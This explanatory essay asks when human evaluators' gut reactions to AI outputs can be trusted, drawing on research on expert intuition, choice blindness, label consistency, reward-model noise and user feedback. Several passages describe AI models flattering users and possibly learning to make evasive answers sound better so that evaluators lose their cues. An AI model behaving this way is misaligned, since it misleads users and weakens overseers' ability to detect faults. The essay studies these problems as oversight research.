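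Kass's warning about a slippery slope was partly right. Some people did cite IVF in defence of cloning, as he expected. He also thought people would lose the ability to draw a line between the two, but most Americans still opposed human cloning in 2015, when IVF had been producing children for 37 years. McConnell and Kennett report Gallup figures in which opposition fell from about 90% to about 80% over the fifteen years to 2015.

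Kass's deepest objection is about what it means to have a child, so no number of healthy, well-loved children would count as evidence against it. Caplan would say that the families' happiness is what matters, and that Kass has nothing left to object to. Kass would say that he predicted customers would be contented. Whether IVF was a false alarm, and whether people corrected a mistake when their aversion faded, therefore dep
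ends partly on what one thinks can make a practice wrong.

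## When can a trained intuition be trusted?

Repugnance at cloning is hard to check, but a fire commander who senses that a floor is about to give way soon finds out whether it does. Psychologists have therefore been able to compare many professionals' hunches with what happened afterwards. Some professionals had very good intuitions, while others with plenty of experience did worse than a simple formula.

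### Regular cues and practice

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out when trained intuition can be trusted. They came from opposing camps. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and carried it out if it seemed to work. Kahneman, as a young man, had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. The two expected to disagree about a lot but found that they mostly agreed.

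They adopted a definition by the psychologist Herbert Simon, for whom intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings back information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. If this is right, an intuition can be skilled only under two conditions:

1. The environment contains regular cues, meaning features that go reliably with what the person is trying to judge, even if nobody can name them.
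2. The person has had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Experience can only teach people patterns that exist. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, but a share price gives no comparable sign of where it will go next, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted it. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. A pattern doesn't have to hold every time, however. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill shows over time because some bets are better than others.

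These conditions were met in a neonatal intensive care unit where nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular incidents with them. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses' intuition resembles the inarticulate wisdom that Kass claimed for repugnance, except that blood tests could confirm it, and the researchers eventually put the cues into words and taught them to new nurses.

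Skill at one task often doesn't carry over to a related one. Auditors who are good with hard data, such as the money customers owe a firm, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. "Is this evaluator an expert?" is therefore a poor question. A programmer who can sense that a piece of code will break may have no sense of whether a chatbot's legal advice is sound.

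People also can't tell by introspection which of their intuitions are skilled. Good hunches and bad guesses both come to mind effortlessly, and people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, even when it is scant and poor. Kahneman and Klein accept that real experts are good at noticing when a situation is abnormal. A doctor may sense that a case fits no familiar illness and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. But this is a judgement about the patient, and it doesn't show the doctor whether their own feeling came from skill. Kahneman and Klein conclude that it is safer to assess an intuition by looking at the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

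### Kind and wicked environments

Long practice can also make intuitions worse. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked if the feedback is absent or biased. Meteorologists work in a kind environment. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, regardless of what she predicted, and her forecast has no effect on the weather.

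Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's best example of a wicked environment, the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. The patients he worried about did fall ill, because he infected them. He had plenty of practice and feedback, and all the feedback made his intuition look excellent.

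Hogarth and his co-authors later distinguished the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they learned, in a paper whose abstract the engineer Marc Brooker (2019) quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. They call an environment kind when the two settings match closely and wicked when they don't. This definition covers a case that the feedback version can miss, in which someone learned from excellent feedback but now has a different job.

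### Doctors' feelings about sick children

One study of gut feelings in medicine is particularly close to what AI overseers would like to do, because it looked at unease that persisted after a reassuring examination. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,890 children and teenagers who saw a primary care doctor in Belgium. The doctors recorded their clinical impression of each patient and, separately, whether they felt that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why.

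The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill. Six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt that something was wrong with two of the six, and also with 44 of the 3,363 who turned out to be fine:

| | Felt something was wrong | No such feeling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious infection | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| No serious infection | 44 | 3,319 | 3,363 |

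The hit rate was therefore 33% and the false-alarm rate 1.3%. The likelihood ratio, which is the first divided by the second, was 25.5, so doctors were 25.5 times as likely to have the feeling about a child with a serious infection as about a child without one. Overall, a child in this group had about a 1 in 560 chance of a serious infection. If the doctor had the feeling, the chance was 2 in 46, or about 1 in 23.

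This is impressive for a feeling that went against the doctor's own assessment. But 44 of the 46 alarms were false, and four of the six infected children did not make the doctor uneasy. The hit rate is also based on only those six children. The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82, and the ratio would have been about 13 if the doctors had felt uneasy about one of the six rather than two. The result supports taking a second look at a child who worries the doctor, but not treating a lack of worry as an all-clear.

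The feeling was more common when the child was drowsy or breathing abnormally, and much more common when a parent said the illness was unlike any the child had had before. These are regular cues, and doctors see many feverish children and presumably hear about some of the ones who get worse. So both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold at least in part.

A later study was less favourable. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (2018) examined children with respiratory infections in primary care and found no evidence that the doctor's gut feeling predicted a return visit with signs of deterioration. The feeling was associated with later admission to hospital, but the association disappeared once the researchers took account of wheezing and recession (the skin sucking in around the ribs as the child breathes). The doctors' feelings may have been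 a reaction to those two signs. That would fit Simon's definition, and it suggests that a gut feeling is most useful where nobody has yet written down the cues behind it, since a checklist of known cues may do the same job more consistently.

### Unfamiliar moral problems

Childhood illness was already a familiar problem when researchers began studying doctors' gut feelings about sick children. Greene and Railton, whose disagreement about training moral intuitions came up in the discussion of Huckleberry Finn, have also argued about what happens to intuitions when a problem is new.

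Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the mind to a camera. Its automatic settings are emotional responses, which are fast and usually good enough, and its manual mode is conscious reasoning. He argues that automatic responses can draw on only three sources: natural selection, which may have left people with a tendency to fear snakes; culture, which teaches them to fear guns; and personal experience, such as touching a hot stove. If none of these has provided enough experience of a problem, it would be a "cognitive miracle" for people's instincts about it to be reliably good. People should therefore rely less on emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar.

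This argument is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on any view about which acts are right or wrong. Greene counts bioethics among the unfamiliar problems, along with climate change and global terrorism, so he has a reason to discount repugnance at cloning without first showing that cloning is acceptable. He also uses the argument to support consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences. That requires further claims about which moral judgements come from emotion, but one can accept his advice about unfamiliar problems without taking that step.

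The philosopher Michael Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, objects that nobody can say which problems are unfamiliar. Greene's own examples conflict. He treats learning to drive as an unfamiliar problem but the fear of guns as instilled by culture, although cars and guns are both fairly recent inventions and most learner drivers grew up riding in cars. Nearly every decision is partly familiar and partly new. Greene's argument may also be circular, because he defines an unfamiliar problem as one with which people have *inadequate* experience. Calling a problem unfamiliar then already implies that intuition can't cope with it.

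Dale thinks the concept of unfamiliarity should be dropped. That seems too strong, at least for practical purposes. Kahneman and Klein's conditions serve much of the purpose Greene intended for "unfamiliar", and they can be applied to one task at a time. For example, someone can find out what feedback radiologists or moderators get without deciding how new their problems are.

In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), Railton argues that affect, meaning feeling in general, is "a flexible learning system" rather than an automatic setting. It keeps updating a person's sense of what is good or bad about their options. He imagines a defence lawyer with a strong case who senses, without knowing why, that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling draws on years in court. Railton also defends people who condemn the consensual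 sibling incest described in Haidt's interviews but can't say why. The siblings in the story came to no harm, but they took a reckless risk with their relationship, and people may be responding to that risk.

The lawyer had met many juries before, so to answer Greene, Railton also needs to show that learning can extend to cases the learner has never met. He gives evidence for this in *Moral Learning* (2016). Rats build a mental map as they explore a maze. When a rat later rests, the same brain cells become active again in sequences that trace routes through the maze, including short cuts the rat has never taken. Monkeys form expectations about new situations by analogy with old ones. Railton thinks people learn about the social world in a similar way, partly by imagining what others would feel, so they can have a well-founded reaction to an act that is new to them.

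Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, accepts much of this but responds with a different rat experiment. Researchers trained a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then fed it until it lost interest in eating and put it back by the lever. Under some conditions it kept pressing. The training had attached a good feeling to the action itself, with no link to the food, so the feeling remained after the rat stopped wanting food. A rat using a map or some other model of its surroundings could have adjusted. Greene thinks many moral intuitions resemble the lever-pressing. He concedes that some may rest on unconscious models, as in Railton's maze examples, but he expects those to be inflexible too, just as people can't change what sounds grammatical to them when someone announces a new rule of grammar.

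Greene adds that even a sophisticated learner needs good data and a good trainer. Good data are representative of the cases the person will face later, so learning to fish in the Caribbean is decent preparation for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. A good trainer is any source of feedback that rewards what the person values. As an example of a bad trainer, Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison it can't taste. Because each meal is pleasant, the rat learns to seek out the food that is killing it.

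Railton had acknowledged similar limits, writing that if people's experience is "impoverished, unrepresentative, or biased", their responses will be as well. Greene describes the remaining disagreement as one of emphasis, and compares it with Kahneman and Klein's failure to disagree. Railton's evidence refutes the simple rule that reactions to new things are worthless. But the rats he describes had explored most of the maze before they found the short cut, so a reaction to something new still needs to be based on relevant experience.

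### Faults that evaluators can learn to sense

AI evaluators satisfy the conditions best when they judge whether a machine wrote a text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to label 300 English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by AI, and to explain each decision. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing was wrong about one article. It beat most of the automatic detectors tested, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to seem more human. People who seldom used AI for writing did little better than guessing. They caught slightly more than half of the AI articles and mislabeled about half of the human ones as AI.

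The five had no special training and got no feedback from the researchers, but they had probably been getting feedback for years without noticing. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph knows that a machine wrote it, and most people also read plenty of text that they know a human wrote. Frequent users therefore keep seeing correctly labelled examples of both kinds. The cues are also regular. In their explanations, the five often pointed to words that AI models overuse, but also to qualities such as formality and a lack of originality.

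This is limited evidence about gut reactions because the readers had to write a paragraph defending each answer, so they were reasoning as well as reacting, and because a majority vote can hide individual mistakes. More importantly, sounding like a machine is not a fault in most senses that matter for safety, since an article can have every mark of AI prose and be entirely accurate. By analogy with the auditors, people who are very good at recognising machine text may be no better than anyone else at recognising a false claim in it.

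The same conditions favour evaluators who sense that code won't run, because programmers can test that feeling by running the code and will have done so thousands of times. They do not favour a programmer who senses a security hole, which may go unnoticed for years. Specialists who judge factual answers in their own field are somewhere in between. A pharmacist may feel that a dose looks too high because pharmacists see many doses and colleagues correct their mistakes. A generalist has no such background, and the text itself may contain no cue, since a fluent model can state a wrong dose in the same tone as a right one.

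### Faults that give little feedback

Most preference labelling fails the second condition. An evaluator compares two answers to a question about chest pain, prefers one and moves on to the next pair without learning whether the rejected answer would have harmed somebody or saved a life. Even ten thousand such comparisons provide almost no practice in Kahneman and Klein's sense, because the evaluator gets no feedback on outcomes.

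The feedback that evaluators do get may teach them the wrong skill. Suppose a company scores its evaluators on how often they agree with one another. They will learn to predict what their colleagues like, and their agreement rate will rise. If they are all impressed by confident answers, they will learn to prefer confident answers even when those are wrong, and this would feel to them like growing expertise.

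People who approve the actions of AI agents get feedback that depends on their own decisions. Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for permission to delete a folder that it describes as unused. If she approves and the folder was needed, she will find out, probably soon. If she has a bad feeling and denies the request, she may never learn whether deleting the folder would have done any harm. She therefore finds out about many of her misses but few of her false alarms, which can also change how readily she objects.

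Flattery is a hard case. Its cues are regular, since praise is easy to spot, and people have long dealt with human flatterers, so it should count as familiar by Greene's standard. But users resemble the rat with the poisoned food, because a flattering reply is pleasant at once and the harm, such as a bad business plan that nobody criticised, arrives months later if at all. By then the user may not connect it with the chatbot. Some of what people know about human flatterers may also not apply to chatbots. People can ask what a flattering colleague wants from them, but that question has no obvious answer for a chatbot.

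Deception by a capable model may not meet even the first condition for long. Developers train AI models on evaluators' objections, so the models change in response to the people who judge them, whereas buildings don't change how they collapse after commanders learn the warning signs. If evaluators dislike answers that sound evasive, training makes such answers rarer. It may do this by making the model more candid or by making the same evasions sound better. In the second case, evaluators lose the cue they had learned, but the fault remains. Cues also go out of date even when models aren't trained on evaluators' objections. The AI articles in Russell and colleagues' study came from models that companies have since replaced, and a reader who learned the words those models tended to use would have to learn new ones.

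Evaluators have little chance to learn from failures that are severe but rare. If one output in 100,000 helps someone towards a serious crime, an evaluator who reads 10,000 outputs will probably never see one, let alone enough to learn what they have in common. Developers can show evaluators artificial cases, but these may not resemble the real ones, a concern raised by both Hogarth's later definition and Greene's fishing example.

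These conditions favour trusting an experienced evaluator's gut about machine-sounding prose, code that fails when run, and mistakes in a field where the evaluator has often been corrected. They don't favour trusting it about advice that harms people later and elsewhere, flattery, deception by a model that developers have trained on evaluators' reactions, or very rare disasters. Unease about this second group may still be right. Kahneman and Klein stress that rough mental shortcuts often work, and a doctor's false alarms about children did little harm compared with a missed infection. But having seen thousands of cases gives hardly any reason to believe an evaluator about the second group, though it is a good reason to believe them about the first.

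## Would evaluators react the same way twice?

If one of two answers is better, an evaluator who prefers the first on Monday and the second on Thursday was wrong once. Consistency is easier to test than accuracy, because researchers only have to show the same person the same answers again and don't need to know which is better. They seldom do this, so most preference datasets contain only one judgement per person per item, which isn't enough to measure consistency.

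### Asking the same person again

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to what a developer would want to know. Ten people favoured the same response in 68% of comparisons. They were judging answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they presumably cared about them more than a crowdworker would. They favoured the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had called it "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use when they tested their reward model.

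Some arithmetic turns these figures into error rates. Suppose each person has a settled preference about each pair, but on any one occasion picks the other response with probability *e*. They will match themselves if they slip on neither occasion or on both:

$$P(\text{match}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

A match rate of 68% then implies that people slip 20% of the time. The figure is 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. These are rough estimates, because participants could also answer "about the same", which counts as a mismatch, and some may have sincerely changed their minds. The match rate also limits accuracy. When a question has one right answer, at least one answer in each mismatched pair must be wrong, so people whose answers match 68% of the time can be right at most 84% of the time.

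In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran a much longer retest. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and hid six repeated pairs among dozens of others in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, nearly everybody agreed about three easy pairs, and the average participant gave their own usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs, the figure was 86 to 88%. Someone who gives their usual answer 87% of the time would give the same answer on any two occasions about 77% of the time, so even the contested choices were somewhat steadier than the judgements of chatbot answers. The comparison is loose, because participants judged patients described by five features, while people judging a chatbot's answer have a whole text to assess.

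People changed their answers most often when the choice was close for them personally. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as waiting time, and then how far apart the two patients were by those weights. On the contested pairs, this gap had a correlation of 0.43 with the stability of people's answers. Rushing doesn't seem to have caused the changes. On one contested pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it.

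*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) also linked hesitation to disagreement. In the study, 300 people compared pairs of chatbot responses through an interface that blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer. Three people judged each pair, and nobody judged a pair twice, so the study measured agreement between people rather than whether each person would make the same choice again. People who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree with the others, while people who simply re-read something were more likely to agree.

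The mouse movements suggest that many people reacted before they had finished reading. They skipped words mainly near the ends of responses, and skipped more of the response they later rejected. They returned to their chosen response in 38% of trials but to the rejected one in only 25%, perhaps to confirm a decision they had nearly made. An evaluator who reads this way may not react to a fault in the last paragraph because they never reach it. However, reading through a small moving window is unnatural, and people may skip more or less on an ordinary screen.

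### Swapping the choice

A quicker way to test a preference is to tell people they chose the option they rejected. Failing to notice the swap is called choice blindness. In the first such experiment, in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed one, they often gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

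Wu (2026) tested this with preference labels in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from the dataset that Anthropic's crowdworkers had labelled. For half of the pairs, they had to explain their choice on the next page. For four of these pairs, that page showed only the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

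One pair of responses explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the response that mentioned the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The next page displayed the other response, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely offering an explanation that can't be the real one.

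Wu had AI models compare each explanation with both responses, and then checked the classifications by hand:

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% |

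Clear confabulation like the Lucifer case was therefore less common than one might infer from the 91%. In 69 of the 182 swaps that nobody objected to, the participant was still describing their original choice, so they still had in mind whatever had made them prefer it. One participant, for example, praised details about what Columbus wanted to do that appeared only in the response they had picked.

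The swaps also came too late to affect any label. In ordinary preference labelling, the choice goes into the dataset as soon as the evaluator makes it, and Wu's participants chose before the page changed. Wu argues that people who stay silent about a swap produce a corrupted training signal. That would be true if a system let the explanation overwrite the choice, but the experiment doesn't show that any of the original choices were wrong, or that people would have chosen differently if asked again.

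Silence is also poor evidence that people noticed nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped people's choices between photographs while measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. They then revealed the trick and asked people to point out the swapped pairs. With colour photographs, 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time but identified 84% afterwards, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned. Ten participants never objected. Most of them said they had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment, and others thought they had pressed the wrong key. Eight of the ten said they had knowingly made up reasons.

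Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about 65% of the swaps they did not report. The figure was 83% in their experiment with colour photographs and 29% in the one with black-and-white faces. Two paragraphs of chatbot prose on an unfamiliar subject may be as hard to tell apart as two strangers' faces. Still, nine of Wu's participants objected to none of their swaps and then described the trick in a questionnaire at the end, so some of the unreported swaps in that experiment had probably been noticed too.

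How often people object also depends heavily on the set-up. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of their swapped political answers when the experimenters used a magic trick on paper, and 41% in a computer version. People may have objected more in the computer version because they know that computers malfunction, whereas they have probably never seen their answers change on a paper questionnaire. The two versions differed in other ways too, but a difference in how real the voters' opinions were is unlikely to explain a more than threefold gap.

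Political surveys provide more direct evidence that people can keep a preference even when they don't notice that their answers have been reversed. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, reversed some of the answers that Argentinians had given shortly before a presidential election. In the online version, participants left 55% of the reversals uncorrected, but rated their confidence in those answers at 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for untouched answers of similar strength. In the face-to-face version, the experimenters added up the altered answers and told people that they favoured the candidate they opposed, but none of them changed their intended vote.

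In a choice blindness experiment, an evaluator who accepts a swap may never have had a preference. Or they may have forgotten which answer was which, assumed they had misclicked, changed their mind on seeing the other answer again, or thought it rude to complain. Their original reaction was meaningless only in the first case, and these experiments can't easily separate that case from the others.

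### Opinions that people do not have

Some evaluators' reactions probably have no opinion behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues call these "non-attitudes", a term from political science, where researchers in the 1960s found that people asked the same survey question months apart would answer almost at random. Non-attitudes, which people give because the form requires an answer, are at one end of a spectrum. Constructed preferences are in the middle. People assemble them on the spot from whatever stands out, so they contain some information but may change with the circumstances. Genuine preferences are at the other end, and they persist. Answers that result from misreading or confusion about the task belong to a separate category, measurement artifacts.

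They propose four tests, each of which changes something that ought not to matter:

| Test | What changes | What an inconsistent answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The occasion | A non-attitude |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | A constructed preference |
| Order | Which response comes first | Careless or minimal effort |
| Cross-item | The example, but not the value at stake | No coherent position, or one still forming |

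The evaluator who gave three very different scores to a chatbot's greeting failed the first test. That case was one of 44 in which an evaluator gave the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected the cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of what a person could plausibly care about.

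Constructed preferences are more interesting for anyone who relies on gut reactions. A chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same evaluator scored the reply 87 once and 54 another time. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, so the evaluator may have had a real reaction each time, but to a different aspect of it. Wording can have a similar effect. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, and rated a near-identical request in other technical terms 0. Across 281 such comparisons, 71% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

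When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the more inconsistent annotators (people who label data), the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But this analysis defined inconsistency differently, as how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to how much they varied across random sets of prompts. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about keeping one's address private and 95 to a request for an ex-partner's address will look inconsistent by this measure, even though they have distinguished a harmless prompt from a dangerous one.

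The filter also made the panel stricter, because the annotators who counted as consistent gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the others would therefore have changed some verdicts even if everyone's reactions had been stable. In simulations with panels of five, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but weak evidence that unstable reactions caused the changes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

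### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Wu's other main experiment measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu randomly reversed 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, trained reward models on them and tested the models on pairs with untouched labels. The reward signal was the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. For a small model, the signal fell by half when 16% of the training labels were wrong, and for a larger one, when 33% were. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the chosen response higher, fell much less. The small model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

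The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this. If evaluators choose A over B with probability *p*, and someone reverses a share *s* of the labels at random, then A wins in the dataset with probability

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

Suppose 90% of evaluators prefer A, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. If 20% of the labels are reversed, A wins 74% of the time and the gap shrinks by about half, to 1.05. A still has the higher score, so an accuracy test counts the pair as correct. With enough data, this would remain true until half of the labels were reversed.

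If every gap shrank in proportion, a developer could still use the model to pick the best of several answers. But real reward models are trained on limited data, and some of their choices do reverse. At 10% corruption, the small model disagreed with the uncorrupted model on about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because roughly 6% of pairs went from right to wrong while 5% went from wrong to right. Wu also used the corrupted models to select the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. With half of the labels reversed, the selected answers were no better than random ones, as expected, since such labels contain no information. Yet the model's scores for the answers it selected kept rising as it had more to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

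It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two further ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward gaps (easy pairs) or those with the smallest (close calls). Reversing the easy pairs left the signal largely intact, while reversing the close calls nearly destroyed it. Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute more than their share to what the model learns. In Bradley-Terry training, a label changes the model in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite label. A correct label has a weight of 0.05 on a pair the model gets right with 95% confidence, and 0.5 on an evenly balanced pair. That can't be the whole explanation, since a *wrong* label on the easy pair would have a weight of 0.95. Perhaps easy pairs have so much in common with other pairs that correct labels elsewhere outweigh the wrong ones.

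People waver most on close calls, but Wu's test was much harsher on preference labelling than ordinary wavering would be. Wu reversed the label on *every* one of the close pairs, whereas an undecided evaluator would get about half of them right. If people really are evenly divided about a pair, evenly split labels record that accurately, and the reward gap should be near zero. The 20% slip rate from the three-day retest also can't be compared directly with Wu's thresholds of 16% and 33%, because the labels in Anthropic's dataset already contained people's ordinary slips before Wu reversed any of them.

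### Is strong aversion steadier than mild preference?

The three-day retest suggests that evaluators are more likely to repeat strong preferences (73.9%) than weak ones (58.6%), but the evidence is thin. If the strength of a preference made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in six, and more often if one accounts for the fact that all 75 comparisons came from ten people. Participants may also have remembered their strong choices better and repeated those answers without having the same reaction again.

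People are more likely to notice when a strong opinion is reversed than when a weak one is. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with various moral statements, then used a trick clipboard to reverse two of the statements. The stronger the opinion, the more likely people were to correct the reversal, but 31% of reversals went unnoticed even when people had chosen the very end of the scale. Rieznik and colleagues found a steeper pattern, with people correcting about a quarter of the reversals of their weakest opinions and well over half for their strongest. In both experiments, however, reversing a strong opinion moved it further along the scale than reversing a weak one, so people may have been noticing the larger change.

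The strength of a preference may also have more effect on whether people speak up about a swap than on whether they notice it. In Grassi and colleagues' experiments, confident participants objected to more swaps at the time, but confidence had little or no clear relation to how many swaps they could identify later. Wu studied strength only in AI models acting as judges, and counted a preference as "weak" when it went against the dataset's label, so "weak" there doesn't mean mildly felt.

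None of these studies measured aversion. Someone who calls one response "much better" may love it or loathe the other. The kidney choices were extremely stable when the patients differed clearly, and there is no reason to think that people felt disgust at the patient they passed over. Choices seem to be more stable when the options are further apart, which often but not always goes with strong feeling. A choice between two equally repellent answers can't express the aversion, so someone's choice could change on a retest even if their aversion had stayed the same.

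### Steady mistakes

People can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), evaluators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay and in the opposite order, their ratings moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. Agreement between evaluators about similarity of meaning was 0.33, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They judged similarity rather than quality, but if evaluators disagreed this much about whether an answer was true, some of them would be wrong every time.

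In training, consistent mistakes can do more harm than random ones. If five evaluators have the same underlying preference and each independently makes a mistake 20% of the time, their majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Adding evaluators doesn't correct a bias they all share, such as a preference for confident answers, and a retest wouldn't reveal it because they would make the same choices again.

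## Which AI failures does aversion catch, miss or wrongly flag?

A retest can show that an evaluator's reaction is consistent, but not that it is right. To check whether it is right, researchers need outputs with known faults, or identical outputs presented with a difference that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a label naming the author. Several recent studies use one of these methods, but nearly all of them record complaints, ratings or choices rather than feelings, so they are indirect evidence about aversion.

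### Faults that users notice

Developers often use AI models to judge other models' answers because that is cheaper than asking people. If these AI judges could spot every fault that bothers users, the users' objections would add nothing. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether they can by having AI models revise flawed answers, with or without a complaint to work from, and checking which revisions fixed the fault.

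The researchers used two sets of answers. For the first, they took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, such as programming problems and logic puzzles, and had another model damage each answer in four ways. It reversed cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one name or number for another, or flipped a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete a database's inactive users became a command to delete all of them. The model that planted the faults also wrote the complaints. The second set came from 1,000 cases in real conversations where users had rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake or asked for clarification. A filter removed complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan.

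| Answers | Revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Large | 86% | 96% |
| Planted faults | Small | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then took the cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the fault, and asked a stronger AI model which of the two revisions was better. In the real conversations, this judge chose the revision that fixed the fault in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. It could also call a tie, so it did not necessarily choose the worse revision in the remaining cases. Revisions made without a complaint tended to change style more and content less, and the judge seems to have rewarded that. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that the users' complaints were mostly useless.

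The paper's title overstates the result, since the large model fixed 70% of the real problems without anyone pointing them out. The blind spot also depends on how capable the judge is. On planted faults that the small model could fix only with help, the strong judge chose the right revision 81% of the time, compared with 68% when the small model was the judge. Newer models may notice some of what these missed. The figures for real conversations are also less reliable than those for planted faults. They come from an automatic check of whether each revision dealt with the complaint, which agreed only weakly with human annotators (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for planted faults). A model that has read the complaint will also pass this check more easily.

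In one variation, Don-Yehiya and colleagues told the revising model only that its answer was wrong, without saying how, which is close to a gut reaction. In a smaller sample of the hard questions, this raised the share of planted faults that the large model fixed from 86% to 90%, and the small model's share from 49% to 60%. An objection can therefore be useful even when the person can't explain it, because it prompts a second look. But nearly all the answers in this test were faulty. Someone who objects on a feeling will sometimes object to a good answer, and the model may then make that answer worse by revising it. The gain in practice would depend on how often that happens.

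### Faults that feel pleasant

Users are much less likely to complain about flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both what people thought of flattering replies and how the replies affected them. The researchers first tested how common flattery was by giving 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases.

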